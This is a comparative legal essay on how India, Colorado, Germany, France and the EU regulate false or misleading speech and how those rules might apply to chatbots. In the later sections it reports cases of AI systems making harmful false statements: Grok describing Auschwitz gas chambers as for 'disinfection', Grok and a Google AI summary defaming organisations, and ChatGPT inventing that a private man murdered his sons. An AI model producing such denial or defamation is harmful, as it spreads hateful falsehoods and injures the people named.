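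Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, so the original law never took effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The repeal is weak evidence that xAI would have won, because Polis had already objected in 2024 that the old law regulated results regardless of intent, and Weiser had called it "really problematic" months before xAI sued.

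The new law mostly requires companies to disclose and explain their use of software in decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that it covers software that processes personal data and has more than a trivial influence on a consequential decision. A company must give notice when it uses such software and, if it turns someone down, explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but cannot demand a correction to an opinion, a prediction or a score. A rejected applicant could therefore use a payslip to correct a wrong employment date without any official deciding whether the software judged the applicant correctly.

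The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Colorado Attorney General must adopt detailed rules before then, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules were still in draft when comments closed on 26 October. Weiser had said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind Weiser, and asked for at least a year to comply. EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

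Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. It had done neither by 16 November, the latest date on the docket. Its main target, the duty of care, is gone, so it would have to challenge the notices and explanations instead. That may be a harder case to win, because a federal judge in *xAI v. Bonta* has declined the company's request to block a California disclosure law.

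## The view that government may flag falsehoods about itself: India's fact-check unit

India's central government planned a fact-check unit that would label online statements about the government as fake, false or misleading. Unlike Colorado's law, this plan would have required officials to decide whether statements were true. The government provided for the unit in April 2023 by amending its rules for internet services. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in September 2024 because two of the three judges who wrote opinions on it thought it unconstitutional.

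### How the label would have worked

Indian law calls a service that carries other people's content an intermediary. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 shields intermediaries from liability for that content if they meet certain conditions. One condition is "due diligence", and the central government makes the rules on what that requires.

Those rules already required intermediaries to make "reasonable efforts" to keep users from sharing material such as obscenity, or misinformation shared "knowingly and intentionally". The amendment to rule 3(1)(b)(v) extended this duty to information about "any business of the Central Government" that the unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. The rule did not define those words or require the unit to hear from the author first.

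Suppose an economist posts that the ministry's survey misses the poorest households and that poverty has risen, and the unit labels the post misleading. Under rule 7, as quoted in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters* (Patel, 2024), an intermediary that failed to observe the rules would lose the Section 79 shield and be "liable for punishment under any law". The economist's post breaks no law, so a platform that kept it up might have faced no liability for it. But rule 7 did not expressly limit the loss of the shield to the labelled post, so a platform with millions of other posts would have had little reason to test the rule by keeping this one up.

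Kunal Kamra, a political stand-up comedian, challenged the amendment, as did two press bodies, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines. No platform challenged it. The challengers pointed out that the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, already ran a fact-check unit that published corrections on social media. The government could therefore already reply to the economist's post. The amendment would have put pressure on platforms to remove it.

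### The case for the unit

The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, argued that false information on social media now spreads too fast and looks too convincing for the state to do nothing. He showed the judges a deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. He also argued that the government knows its own business best, and that the platforms had asked for an official body to check claims about the government. In its written evidence, the government asserted that citizens have a fundamental right to "accurate and true information" and that the state must protect this right.

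Justice Neela Gokhale accepted most of this. She reasoned in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (Gokhale, 2024) that citizens cannot participate meaningfully in democracy if others deliberately mislead them, and that nobody has a right to pass off a known falsehood as truth.

She upheld the rule by reading it narrowly. In her view, the words "knowingly and intentionally" applied to the new clause as well as the old one, so the rule covered only deliberate lies and not satire, criticism or opinion. She also thought a platform could meet its duty to make "reasonable efforts" by adding a disclaimer instead of removing the post.

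On this reading, the government was not judging its own case, because the unit would only identify a falsehood, the platform would decide what to do, and a court would have the last word if anyone sued. Gokhale refused to presume that officials are biased merely because the government appoints them. She also thought it premature to complain about how the unit might behave, since it did not yet exist.

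Gokhale did not find the rule vague either, because people could give "fake", "false" and "misleading" their dictionary meanings. The challengers had given the example of someone who criticises economic policy using data from another source, which the unit might then call fake. She answered that "a fact cannot be fake", and that the rule was aimed at things that do not exist.

If courts had adopted Gokhale's reading, the economist would have been fairly safe. But she acknowledged that a platform cannot tell what a user knew or intended. When the unit labelled the post, the platform would have had to guess whether the economist was lying, with its own legal protection at stake. Users could appeal against a platform's decision, but only to a committee appointed by the central government.

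Her answer on vagueness is also incomplete. Verfassungsblog criticises her for concentrating on falsity and fakery when the rule also covered "misleading" information. One dictionary meaning of "misleading" she relied on was giving "an incorrect interpretation". Much of what economists say about poverty is interpretation, and a ministry will often think its critics have interpreted the figures incorrectly.

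### Vagueness, and where the argument came from

Justice Gautam Patel, who heard the case with Gokhale, disagreed with her on every point. He took his reasoning on vagueness largely from *Shreya Singhal*. In that 2015 ruling, the Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the same Act, which had made offensive online messages punishable by up to three years in prison. In 2012, police near Mumbai had used the section to arrest two young women, one for a Facebook post criticising the shutdown of the city after a politician's death and the other for "liking" it.

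The Supreme Court held that terms such as "grossly offensive" were undefined and covered a great deal of innocent speech. It observed that arguments for the emancipation of women or the abolition of the caste system might badly offend some people. A section that could cover almost any serious dissenting opinion would make people afraid to speak.

The petitioners also challenged Sections 69A and 79. The Court upheld Section 69A, which lets the government order services to block content, because it lists the grounds for blocking and includes safeguards such as written reasons and review by a committee. The Court narrowed Section 79 so that an intermediary would lose its protection from liability by ignoring a court order or an official notice only if the matter related to the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) of the Constitution.

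Patel found "fake", "false" and "misleading" no more precise than the words of Section 66A. He accepted that some things are simply true, such as the Earth's distance from the sun. But India's law of evidence recognises that a fact may be "not proved", meaning neither proved nor disproved, and the rule left no room for that answer. He asked how the unit would treat newspaper reports of a foreign study accusing an Indian company of manipulating its share price. The unit might label the reports false because it disbelieved the study, even though the study had made the accusation.

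The government's own arguments helped Patel. In the same written submissions, it said the three words were capable of "mathematical precision", supplied ten pages of definitions, and compared falsehood to an elephant, which is hard to describe but easy to recognise. It also promised the unit would apply legal standards of proof. Patel asked why the unit should do so when the rule did not require it.

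The comparison with Section 66A is good but imperfect. Someone posting under Section 66A could not tell in advance what was criminal, whereas a platform would know exactly which post the unit had labelled. The vagueness lay in the unit's power to choose which posts to label. The economist could not predict that choice, and a court would have had no standard for calling it wrong. Vagueness doctrine also covers this kind of official discretion, which gives Patel a firmer argument than his more sweeping remark that "truth is indeterminate". That remark is weaker because courts decide what happened every day, though they do so after hearing both sides and under rules of evidence.

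Patel also rejected Gokhale's narrow reading. The new clause began with "or", so he read it as separate from the requirement of knowledge and intent. If that requirement had applied, the clause would have added nothing, because the old rule already covered deliberate falsehoods on any subject. The government had cited the Press Information Bureau's definition of "fake", which covers material spread "intentionally or unintentionally". Patel did not accept that a platform could comply by adding a disclaimer, because the rule required efforts "to not host" the content.

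### Falsity and the right to the truth

Even a clear ban on false statements about the government would have failed Patel's next test, which required a restriction on speech to fall under one of the eight grounds in Article 19(2). The rule restricted speech for being false without linking the falsehood to any of those grounds. The government invoked "the public interest" and "the national interest", but neither is on the list. Patel held that only a constitutional amendment, not legislation or a judgment, could add a ground.

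He suggested that the state might be able to restrict a false report that calls for communal violence on the ground of public order, though a rule against such reports would need guidelines. A false poverty figure, however, seldom relates to any of the eight grounds.

Gokhale gave two answers to this problem. First, she thought deliberate falsehood is not part of the right to free speech, so the state needs no ground for restricting it. Second, she reasoned that *Shreya Singhal* had already narrowed Section 79, so a platform would lose its legal protection only over content that Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict. On that reading, however, the unit's label on the economist's post would have had no legal effect, and it is hard to see why the government would have wanted such an amendment.

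The government also claimed that citizens have a right to true information. This argument would turn the constitutional guarantee of free speech into a reason for restricting speech, because the state could say it was protecting readers' rights by removing what they should not believe. Patel rejected it "without hesitation". He wrote that it is not the government's business to keep citizens from error, and that citizens have a duty to keep the government from error. This closely follows a line in a separate 1950 opinion by Justice Jackson, the author of *Barnette*, although Patel had said he did not need American law to decide the case.

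Kamra's lawyers relied on *United States v. Alvarez* to argue that free speech includes the freedom to lie. Patel declined to consider the point and said that he was not recognising a right to spread falsehoods. He objected to the state deciding on its own what is false and then removing it. He saw nothing wrong with the government answering its critics as strongly as it liked.

### The government as judge, and the different treatment of its critics

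The challengers argued that the amendment was unfair however "false" was defined, because it let the government judge criticism of itself. For example, the government publishes the official poverty figure, and one of its own units would decide whether criticism of that figure was misleading. Patel held that the amendment broke the rules of natural justice. Indian courts use that term for the basic rules of fair procedure, including the rule that nobody may be a judge in their own cause.

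Gokhale's reply that a court would have the last word is correct but does not help the economist much. The case would reach a court only if the platform kept the post up and someone sued or prosecuted the platform, which could avoid that risk by deleting the post. Patel thought no platform would put one user's post ahead of its whole business.

He also found that the amendment violated Article 14, the guarantee of equality, partly because it treated the same words differently depending on where they appeared. The unit could not label the economist's argument in a printed newspaper, but it could if the newspaper posted the article on social media. Patel named poverty levels, economic growth, health and deaths from covid-19 among the subjects on which people publish opposing views.

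The amendment also gave the central government a privilege. Under the old rule, which still covered statements about private companies, a falsehood had to be deliberate. For statements about the central government, the unit's label was enough, even if the user had made an honest mistake. Gokhale thought the difference slight, because ministries could already complain to platforms like any other user, and the unit would merely collect their complaints. But the unit would also decide whether those complaints were justified, a power ordinary users lack.

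The government's "business" had no clear limits either. Mehta said that the Constitution and the official allocation of work among ministries defined this business. Patel found that the corrections the Press Information Bureau had already issued dealt with the police, defence, medicine, elections and even remarks attributed to a former Chief Justice.

### Rules that exceed the Act

The last main ground was that the amendment went beyond the Information Technology Act. Parliament passed the Act, but the government wrote the amendment, and government rules made under an Act may not exceed what it permits. Section 69A of the Act already sets out a procedure for blocking content, with the list of reasons and the safeguards that the Supreme Court praised in *Shreya Singhal*. The challengers argued that the amendment let the government bypass that procedure and obtain removals by threatening platforms'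 protection from liability for users' posts. Patel agreed that the amendment exceeded the Act.

Gokhale thought the two sets of rules complemented each other, and that a platform choosing to block a labelled post would have to follow the blocking procedure. The amendment did not require this, and platforms routinely remove posts under their own terms of service without any such procedure.

This was the easiest defect to cure, because the government could have asked Parliament to amend the Act. But an amendment would not have cured the defects under Articles 14 and 19.

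### A stay and a third judge

Patel and Gokhale delivered conflicting opinions on 31 January 2024, so the case went to a third judge, Atul Chandurkar. The government had promised in April 2023 not to set up the unit for the time being, and had renewed the promise at least a dozen times, but it was no longer willing to wait for the third opinion.

The challengers asked Chandurkar to turn the promise into a court order. They argued that the government had not shown that nearly a year without the unit had caused any harm, as Chandurkar (2024) recounts in *Kunal Kamra And Others Vs Union Of India And Others*. The government replied that unchecked falsehoods threatened the whole public, while the amendment might discourage only a few users. Chandurkar refused the request on 11 March, and two days later the Bombay High Court (2024) formally rejected it by a majority.

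On 20 March the government named the Press Information Bureau's team as the official unit. The Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day. The suspension was to last until the High Court had finished with the case, according to the Indian law firm AZB & Partners (2024). The Supreme Court did not rule on whether the amendment was valid, but its order meant that the unit never used its new power.

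Chandurkar gave his opinion on the amendment itself on 20 September 2024, agreeing with Patel. The Bombay High Court's final judgment in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024) reproduces his conclusions. He found that the amendment violated the rights to equality, to free speech and to practise a profession, and that it went beyond what the Act allowed. He called "fake or false or misleading" vague and overbroad, and held that "knowingly and intentionally" did not apply to the new clause. He also found that the amendment failed the proportionality test and would make intermediaries overcautious, and that the government could not save it by promising to apply it narrowly.

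Chandurkar also held that citizens have a right to free speech but no "right to truth", so the state cannot claim a duty to ensure that they hear only the truth (Benwal 2024, *Citizens Have Right To Free Speech*). *Judgment Matrix* (Gupta 2024), which compares the three opinions, reports that he held that enforcing such a right exceeds what Article 19(2) allows.

Patel had left the court by the time it gave its final judgment on 26 September. Gokhale, one of the two judges who signed the judgment, had voted to uphold the rule, but the majority decision bound her to declare it unconstitutional.

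### What the court left alone

The ruling can be criticised for not going far enough. Chandurkar's listed conclusions do not include a finding that the government may not be the judge in its own case, although that was the most intuitive objection to the unit. He did find a breach of Article 14, but a future government could set up a body with some outside members and argue that the court had never ruled on its fairness.

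The older part of rule 3(1)(b)(v) also survived, because these petitions did not challenge it. Intermediaries must still make reasonable efforts to stop users from knowingly spreading misinformation, including information that is "misleading in nature". This clause does not define its terms or mention Article 19(2) either. It is less dangerous because it requires intent and gives no official the power to label a post. But it is hard to defend if the court's reasoning about falsity is right.

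The Supreme Court is not known to have ruled on whether the amendment was valid, and the High Court's judgment stands unless the Supreme Court overturns it. Other high courts do not have to follow the judgment's reasoning when they examine other laws.

That matters in Karnataka, whose capital, Bengaluru, is the centre of India's technology industry. A draft state bill on misinformation and fake news became public in June 2025. It proposed up to seven years in prison for posting fake news on social media, and a regulatory authority chaired by a state minister. The authority was also to keep content that disrespected Hindu symbols and beliefs off social media. The state government said the text was only a draft, and no version is known to have become law.

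The draft had most of the faults that the Bombay court found in the fact-check unit, and it added prison as a penalty. Its separate offence of misinformation was narrower because it required a knowing or reckless misstatement of fact, exempted opinion and satire, and applied only where the statement harmed interests such as public health, public safety or fair elections. A law limited to falsehoods that threaten public safety would have some connection with public order, one of the eight grounds. The grounds do not include harm to fair elections, so the state would have to connect that harm to one of them.

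### A chatbot that must refuse labelled claims

Suppose the central government revived the unit and barred chatbots from repeating any claim the unit had flagged. A chatbot asked about poverty could then give the ministry's figure but not the economist's argument that the survey misses people.

Most of the Bombay court's reasons would apply unchanged. The rule would again restrict a claim only because the government considered it false, and the government would again be ruling on criticism of itself, under the same undefined words. The government could also do something less drastic, such as publishing its reply to the economist where chatbots could find and cite it.

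The vagueness would be worse for a chatbot than for a platform, because a platform has to find copies of a particular post, while a chatbot writes a new sentence each time. The developer would have to decide whether "some economists think the survey undercounts the poor" repeats the labelled claim. The simplest filter would probably block the whole subject, including criticism the unit had never labelled.

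Gokhale's defence of the amendment would be harder to apply to a chatbot. She upheld the amendment by limiting it to users who knowingly spread falsehoods, but no user has posted the chatbot's answer, and a court could not examine what the model intended. The government might argue that the developer knew the answer was false because it had received the unit's label, but that would prove only that the developer knew the unit's opinion.

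A milder rule might let the chatbot give the economist's view with an official disclaimer. Arguing before Chandurkar in March 2024, a lawyer for the challengers said that a compulsory disclaimer would itself restrict speech and would need one of the eight grounds. The court struck down the amendment without having to decide that question, so an Indian developer could not be sure of the answer.

It is also disputed whether a chatbot is an intermediary at all. The Act's definition covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or "provides any service with respect to that record", and it expressly includes search engines. A company that processes a user's question arguably fits. But the Section 79 shield covers only "third party information", and a chatbot's answer is text produced by the company's own model. The company might therefore be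 an intermediary for what its users type but have no shield for its model's replies. In that case the government could not pressure the company by threatening to remove the shield, and would need a different law.

Officials have tended to assume that the rules apply to chatbots. In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of Prime Minister Narendra Modi as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer violated rule 3(1)(b), which the fact-check amendment had extended. No court tested that claim. Google might have struggled to invoke a right to free speech, because the Karnataka High Court has since held in *X Corp v. Union of India* (2025) that a foreign company cannot claim that right. Indian users could bring such a case, as Kamra did.

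India's rules on synthetic content, in force since 20 February 2026, use the same broad meaning of "intermediary". Intermediaries whose tools let people create realistic artificial audio, images or video must label this material clearly, embed information about its origin where technically feasible, and take reasonable technical steps to keep users from making certain unlawful kinds, such as deceptive fakes of real people or events. The rules also cut intermediaries' deadline for removing content after a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three.

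These duties would cover a fake video of a minister admitting that poverty had risen, but not a chatbot's written answer that it has, because the definition of synthetic content excludes plain text. The label identifies the video as machine-made. Officials can require it without deciding whether poverty has risen, which is usually a much harder question than whether a machine made the video. The ban on deceptive fakes comes closer to a judgement about truth, though it concerns fabricated evidence of what someone did or said.

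The government has strengthened its claim that makers of AI tools are intermediaries by placing these duties on them. The question remains open because the Act defines the term, and the government cannot widen an Act by making rules under it.

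## The European view that some proven falsehoods may be banned

The Bombay High Court refused to let officials restrict speech merely because it was false, but several European states ban a few specific falsehoods, above all denial of the Holocaust, and courts have upheld those bans. Defenders of these bans argue that trials, documents and witnesses have settled certain facts beyond serious dispute, and that denying those facts injures people. They believe a democracy may forbid the denial as long as an independent court can test each restriction. They do not ask for an official to rule regularly on new claims, as India's fact-check unit would have done.

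The European Convention does not list truth among the reasons for limiting speech, so a government that bans a falsehood must also show what harm the falsehood does. The relative importance of harm and falsity in justifying a ban affects whether bans could ever extend from Holocaust denial to a chatbot's mistakes about poverty.

### A condition on a meeting in Munich

In May 1991 a branch of the NPD, a German far-right party, held a meeting in Munich with the writer David Irving as its main speaker. In its invitation, the branch questioned whether Germans should let others use recent history to blackmail them. The city allowed the meeting on condition that the organisers stop anyone from denying or doubting the Nazi persecution of the Jews, if necessary by ending the event. Irving had agreed not to mention "Auschwitz", but an administrative court pointed out that a speaker can deny the gas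 chambers without using the word. An AI output filter that looked only for that word would also miss such denials.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (1994), Germany's constitutional court, unanimously rejected the party's complaint. It reasoned that opinions cannot be true or false, so the constitution protects them whether or not they have any basis. The court said the constitution protects factual claims because people need them to form opinions. It does not protect claims that the speaker knows are false or that have been proved false, because they don't help people form opinions. The court held that denial of the persecution was such a claim, citing countless eyewitness accounts, documents, criminal trials and the work of historians.

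The judges also gave a second reason, which would have decided the case for the city even if falsity alone had not been enough. The meeting was about whether Germany was open to blackmail, so the denial might count as a premise of a political opinion and gain some protection. The city could still forbid it, because German courts treat it as an insult to the Jews living in Germany, and the constitution names personal honour as a ground for limiting speech.

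The Bundesverfassungsgericht also set limits. The state may not demand so much care about truth that people keep quiet about things they are allowed to say. If separating fact from judgement would distort a statement's meaning, courts must treat the whole statement as opinion. Three months earlier, in *Book about war guilt* (1994), the court had sided with an author who claimed that Germany's enemies had forced the Second World War on it. Officials had listed his book as a danger to young people. The judges considered guilt for a war a complex judgement that cannot be reduced to a claim of fact.

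Most answers about poverty resemble the war-guilt book because they mix figures with judgement. But a chatbot that misquotes the ministry's published figure makes a provably false claim, which the German formula, read literally, would not protect even though it insults nobody. The court's warning about frightening people into silence is the main safeguard against such a reading, though a rather loose one.

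Germany has since made Holocaust denial a separate crime. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026), the offence covers the statement that Auschwitz was a labour camp, not an extermination camp.

### Why Garaudy lost and Perinçek won

The European Court of Human Rights has heard two well-known cases about people punished by states for contradicting accepted history. Roger Garaudy, a French philosopher, published a book in 1995 that disputed the reality and scale of the Nazi genocide. French courts gave him suspended prison sentences and fines, partly under a 1990 law against contesting the crimes tried at Nuremberg. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court declared his complaint inadmissible, relying on Article 17 of the Convention, which stops people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. It held that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust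 was one of the most serious forms of racial defamation of Jews and incitement to hatred against them, and was not historical research.

In speeches in Switzerland in 2005, Doğu Perinçek, the leader of a small Turkish party, called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". He accepted that massacres and deportations had taken place, but denied that they amounted to genocide. Swiss courts fined him for racial discrimination. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to seven, that Switzerland had violated his freedom of expression.

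The Grand Chamber said that states may punish Holocaust denial less because the Holocaust is an established fact than because, given the history of the states concerned, denying it always implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy. It expressly declined to rule on whether the killings of Armenians were a genocide, so its distinction between the two cases did not rest on one genocide being proven and the other not. Perinçek's speeches did not carry the same implication as Holocaust denial. He blamed "imperialists" and not the Armenians, and the judges found no call for hatred. Switzerland had no close connection with events in the Ottoman Empire ninety years earlier, and no tension in Switzerland made the speeches dangerous. The Swiss courts seemed to have punished him for disagreeing with the established view.

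Seven judges dissented. They considered the genocide just as clearly established, and thought it made no sense for the protection of its victims' descendants to depend on the country in which someone denied it. The majority's approach does have this drawback, since the same statement can be a crime in one state and protected speech in another. But if established truth were enough to justify a ban, as the dissenters proposed, every state would have to decide which events qualify.

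In 2012 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews the country's laws, struck down a ban on denying genocides that French law had recognised, because parliament would have been punishing people for disputing its own declarations. In 2016 the Council upheld the ban on Holocaust denial, which relies on the findings of a court.

After *Perinçek*, a European state that wants to ban a denial must prove that it is false and also show that it attacks a group of people or does comparable harm. A rule that chatbots must never contradict official poverty statistics would have trouble meeting the second requirement, even if the statistics were accurate.

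### A false newspaper and a French election law

*Salov v. Ukraine* (2005) concerned a lie with no racial element. During the 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov, a lawyer for one of the candidates, handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma was dead. A Ukrainian court convicted him of interfering with voters' rights and gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10, noting that Salov had not produced the forgery, doubted the story himself, and had reached very few people. It held that Article 10 does not forbid people to discuss information "even if it is strongly suspected that this information might not be truthful".

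That sentence matters for chatbots because much of what people ask them about is uncertain. A chatbot that mentions a report of the president's death and adds that it cannot confirm the report is doing roughly what Salov did. A rule that made it suppress every unconfirmed report would go further than Ukraine did. However, a chatbot with millions of users could not claim, as Salov could, that hardly anyone heard the report from it.

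France's law of December 2018 on the manipulation of information is probably the most carefully drafted truth rule in any democracy. It applies from three months before the month of a national or European election until the vote. A candidate, a party, the public prosecutor or anyone else with an interest in the matter can ask a judge to stop the online spread of inaccurate or misleading claims of fact that are likely to distort the vote. The judge must decide within 48 hours.

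Opposition members of parliament and senators challenged the law. In decision 2018-773 DC, the Constitutional Council upheld this procedure but read it narrowly. A judge may act only if all of these conditions are met:

- Someone can demonstrate objectively that the claim is false. Opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations do not qualify.
- The spread is massive, deliberate, and either artificial or automated, for example through paid promotion or networks of fake accounts.
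- The claim is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- The risk that it will distort the vote is also manifest.

The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du mardi 03 juillet 2018* (2018) reproduces an earlier draft that referred to claims spread "in bad faith". Parliament replaced this with "deliberately", which is easier to prove because a person can deliberately spread a claim they believe. The Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (2018) sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking its separate Article L. 163-1, but not for spreading falsehoods. That article requires large platforms to reveal who pays to promote political content during the campaign.

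The first known attempt to use the procedure failed. In May 2019 two Communist politicians asked a Paris judge to make Twitter take down a post by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had written that May Day protesters had "attacked" a hospital. Protesters had entered the hospital's grounds, but videos suggested that they were fleeing the police. The judge considered the post exaggerated but not baseless, and found no sign that it had been spread by artificial or automated means.

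This outcome supports both sides. The conditions kept a court from intervening in an ordinary political argument, as intended. But the minister's claim was influential because of his office, and he didn't need bots to spread it. A law that applies only to manifest falsehoods spread by artificial means will miss many of the falsehoods that change people's minds. A looser law would give judges two days to settle questions that historians might still dispute years later.

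In the poverty example, a French judge could probably not act against an economist's post saying that the official survey misses the poorest households, because no one could prove it false within 48 hours, if at all. The judge would have much stronger grounds to act against a network of fake accounts circulating a forged ministry report a week before the vote.

### The Avia law

Two years later, the Constitutional Council's ruling on the Avia law showed how much depends on who decides whether content is illegal. The law, sponsored by Laetitia Avia, aimed to clear hateful material from the internet quickly. Platforms would have had 24 hours after any user's complaint to remove manifestly illegal content in a long list of categories, including Holocaust denial, and one hour to remove material that the administration identified as terrorist propaganda or child sexual abuse. They could have been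 fined €250,000 for each failure.

In decision 2020-801 DC, the Council struck down both duties. It did not question that Holocaust denial is illegal. The one-hour duty failed because the administration alone would decide what was illegal, and a platform could not get a ruling from a judge before the hour was up. The 24-hour duty failed because platforms would have had to decide difficult legal questions themselves for every complaint, and they faced a fine even for a first mistake, with no clear excuse for honest error. They would have removed lawful posts to be safe. Most of the rest of the law depended on these duties, so the Council struck that down too.

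The objections to the Avia law are much the same as those to India's fact-check unit. They would also apply to a law that threatened developers with large fines unless their models blocked certain answers, even if every forbidden claim were false.

### Grok on Auschwitz

In November 2025 Grok told an X user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection" and not mass murder, according to DW. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* reports that the comments had a million views while still online. Grok later posted that the answer was wrong and that someone had deleted it. When the Associated Press tested the chatbot soon after, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate.

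Paris prosecutors added the comments to an existing inquiry into X and said they would analyse how the AI worked. In February 2026, their office listed denial of crimes against humanity alongside suspected offences involding child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes and the extraction of data (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Investigators searched X's Paris offices that month. Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not appear for voluntary interviews in April.

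On 6 May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation, a step that comes well before any trial. Musk has called the inquiry politically motivated. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was about to publish a book calling for Musk's formal investigation. No later step is known, and no court has decided whether Grok's answer was a crime.

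If the European view covers any false chatbot answer, it covers Grok's. No reasonable judge would doubt that the answer was false, and the ban on saying it has survived review in both Paris and Strasbourg. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) describes the suspicion as complicity in denial by Grok, but software cannot commit a crime, so it is hard to identify anyone who committed the offence.

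### Injunctions for the people a chatbot defames

German courts have found it easier to deal with false answers when the injured party sues to stop them. In August 2025 Grok replied to a post on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on public money. The list included Campact, a campaign group that denies receiving any. On 23 September a regional court, the LG Hamburg (2025), ordered xAI not to repeat the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000.

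The court held xAI responsible for the reply even though a machine had written it, because xAI ran the account and had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them there. It also reasoned that users would not discount the claim because it came from a chatbot, since Grok describes its statements as based on facts. American critics of the FTC dismiss such slogans as puffery, but here one helped make the company responsible for its product's statements.

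The court treated the claim as false without investigating Campact's accounts. German law puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a factual claim that damages a reputation. Campact denied the claim and xAI submitted nothing on the point, which was enough for the order. This is a practical way to handle a disputed fact between two parties, but it does not prove a claim false in the way historians have disproved Holocaust denial. It would be a poor model for a law about poverty, where the party claiming injury might be the ministry. The order was provisional, and no appeal or final judgment is known.

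In May 2026 a Munich court went into much more detail in a case against Google. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a publishing house. The AI summary for that search began with "yes", accused the publisher of tricking customers into subscriptions, and linked it to dubious companies with which it had no connection. One cited source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

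The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI-generated summary. The summary was a new text rather than a list of other people's pages, and it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked results, so the plaintiff, a publisher, had nobody else to sue. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have looked it up, and that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check its answers.

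But the court refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because that claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publisher had offered no evidence that it was false. The court also refused to ban an unfavourable conclusion that readers might draw but that the summary never stated. Defenders of the European view have this kind of claim-by-claim testing in mind. The court needed 91 numbered paragraphs to deal with two AI summaries, which makes it hard to see how chatbots' answers in general could be checked this way. No appeal decision is known.

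### Invented facts about private people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, contains the closest thing Europe has to a duty of accuracy for chatbots. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and whoever controls it to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors, given the data's purpose. An error as minor as a wrong date of birth is enough, and nobody has to prove that it damaged a reputation.

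In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint because ChatGPT repeatedly guessed a public figure's birthday wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base.

noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is far more disturbing. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, and it mixed this with correct details about his home town and the number of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the internet for such questions and no longer told the story. No decision on either complaint is known.

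OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of European data protection authorities said in 2024 that such warnings help but do not by themselves satisfy the accuracy principle, because people are likely to take the answers as fact. Developers have a better argument that correcting these errors goes beyond a "reasonable step", because nobody can yet correct one fact in a trained model the way one corrects a database entry, and a filter on a person's name suppresses true answers along with false ones. Regulators also disagree about whether a model itself stores personal data or only produces it when someone asks, which affects whether a developer has to change the model or only its answers.

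The GDPR's accuracy duty threatens debate less than a general truth mandate would, because it concerns facts about identifiable living people, and the person affected usually knows the right answer, as Holmen knows how many sons he has. The GDPR does not cover companies, as the LG München I noted in the Google case, and it does not entitle a ministry to correct what a chatbot says about poverty.

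### What the EU's two newer laws require

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 defines illegal content by reference to other EU laws and the laws of member states. Holocaust denial is therefore illegal content in Germany, but a mistaken claim about poverty is not illegal content unless it breaks one of those laws. The Act itself contains no ban on false statements, though American critics sometimes describe it as a law against misinformation.

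The criticism has some basis. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and lawful disinformation can contribute to those risks. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may demote too many claims, even though the Act does not tell it which ones to demote. Whether this happens depends largely on how the European Commission enforces the Act. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, none of which required it to judge whether users' posts were true. It has also opened an investigation into X over systemic risks from Grok, according to Advant Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026). No outcome is known.

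These duties apply to Grok because it is part of X, and to Google's summaries because they are part of a search engine. It is less clear how far they apply to a standalone chatbot. The Act's protection for companies that host other people's content did not cover Google in the Munich case, because the summary was Google's own content.

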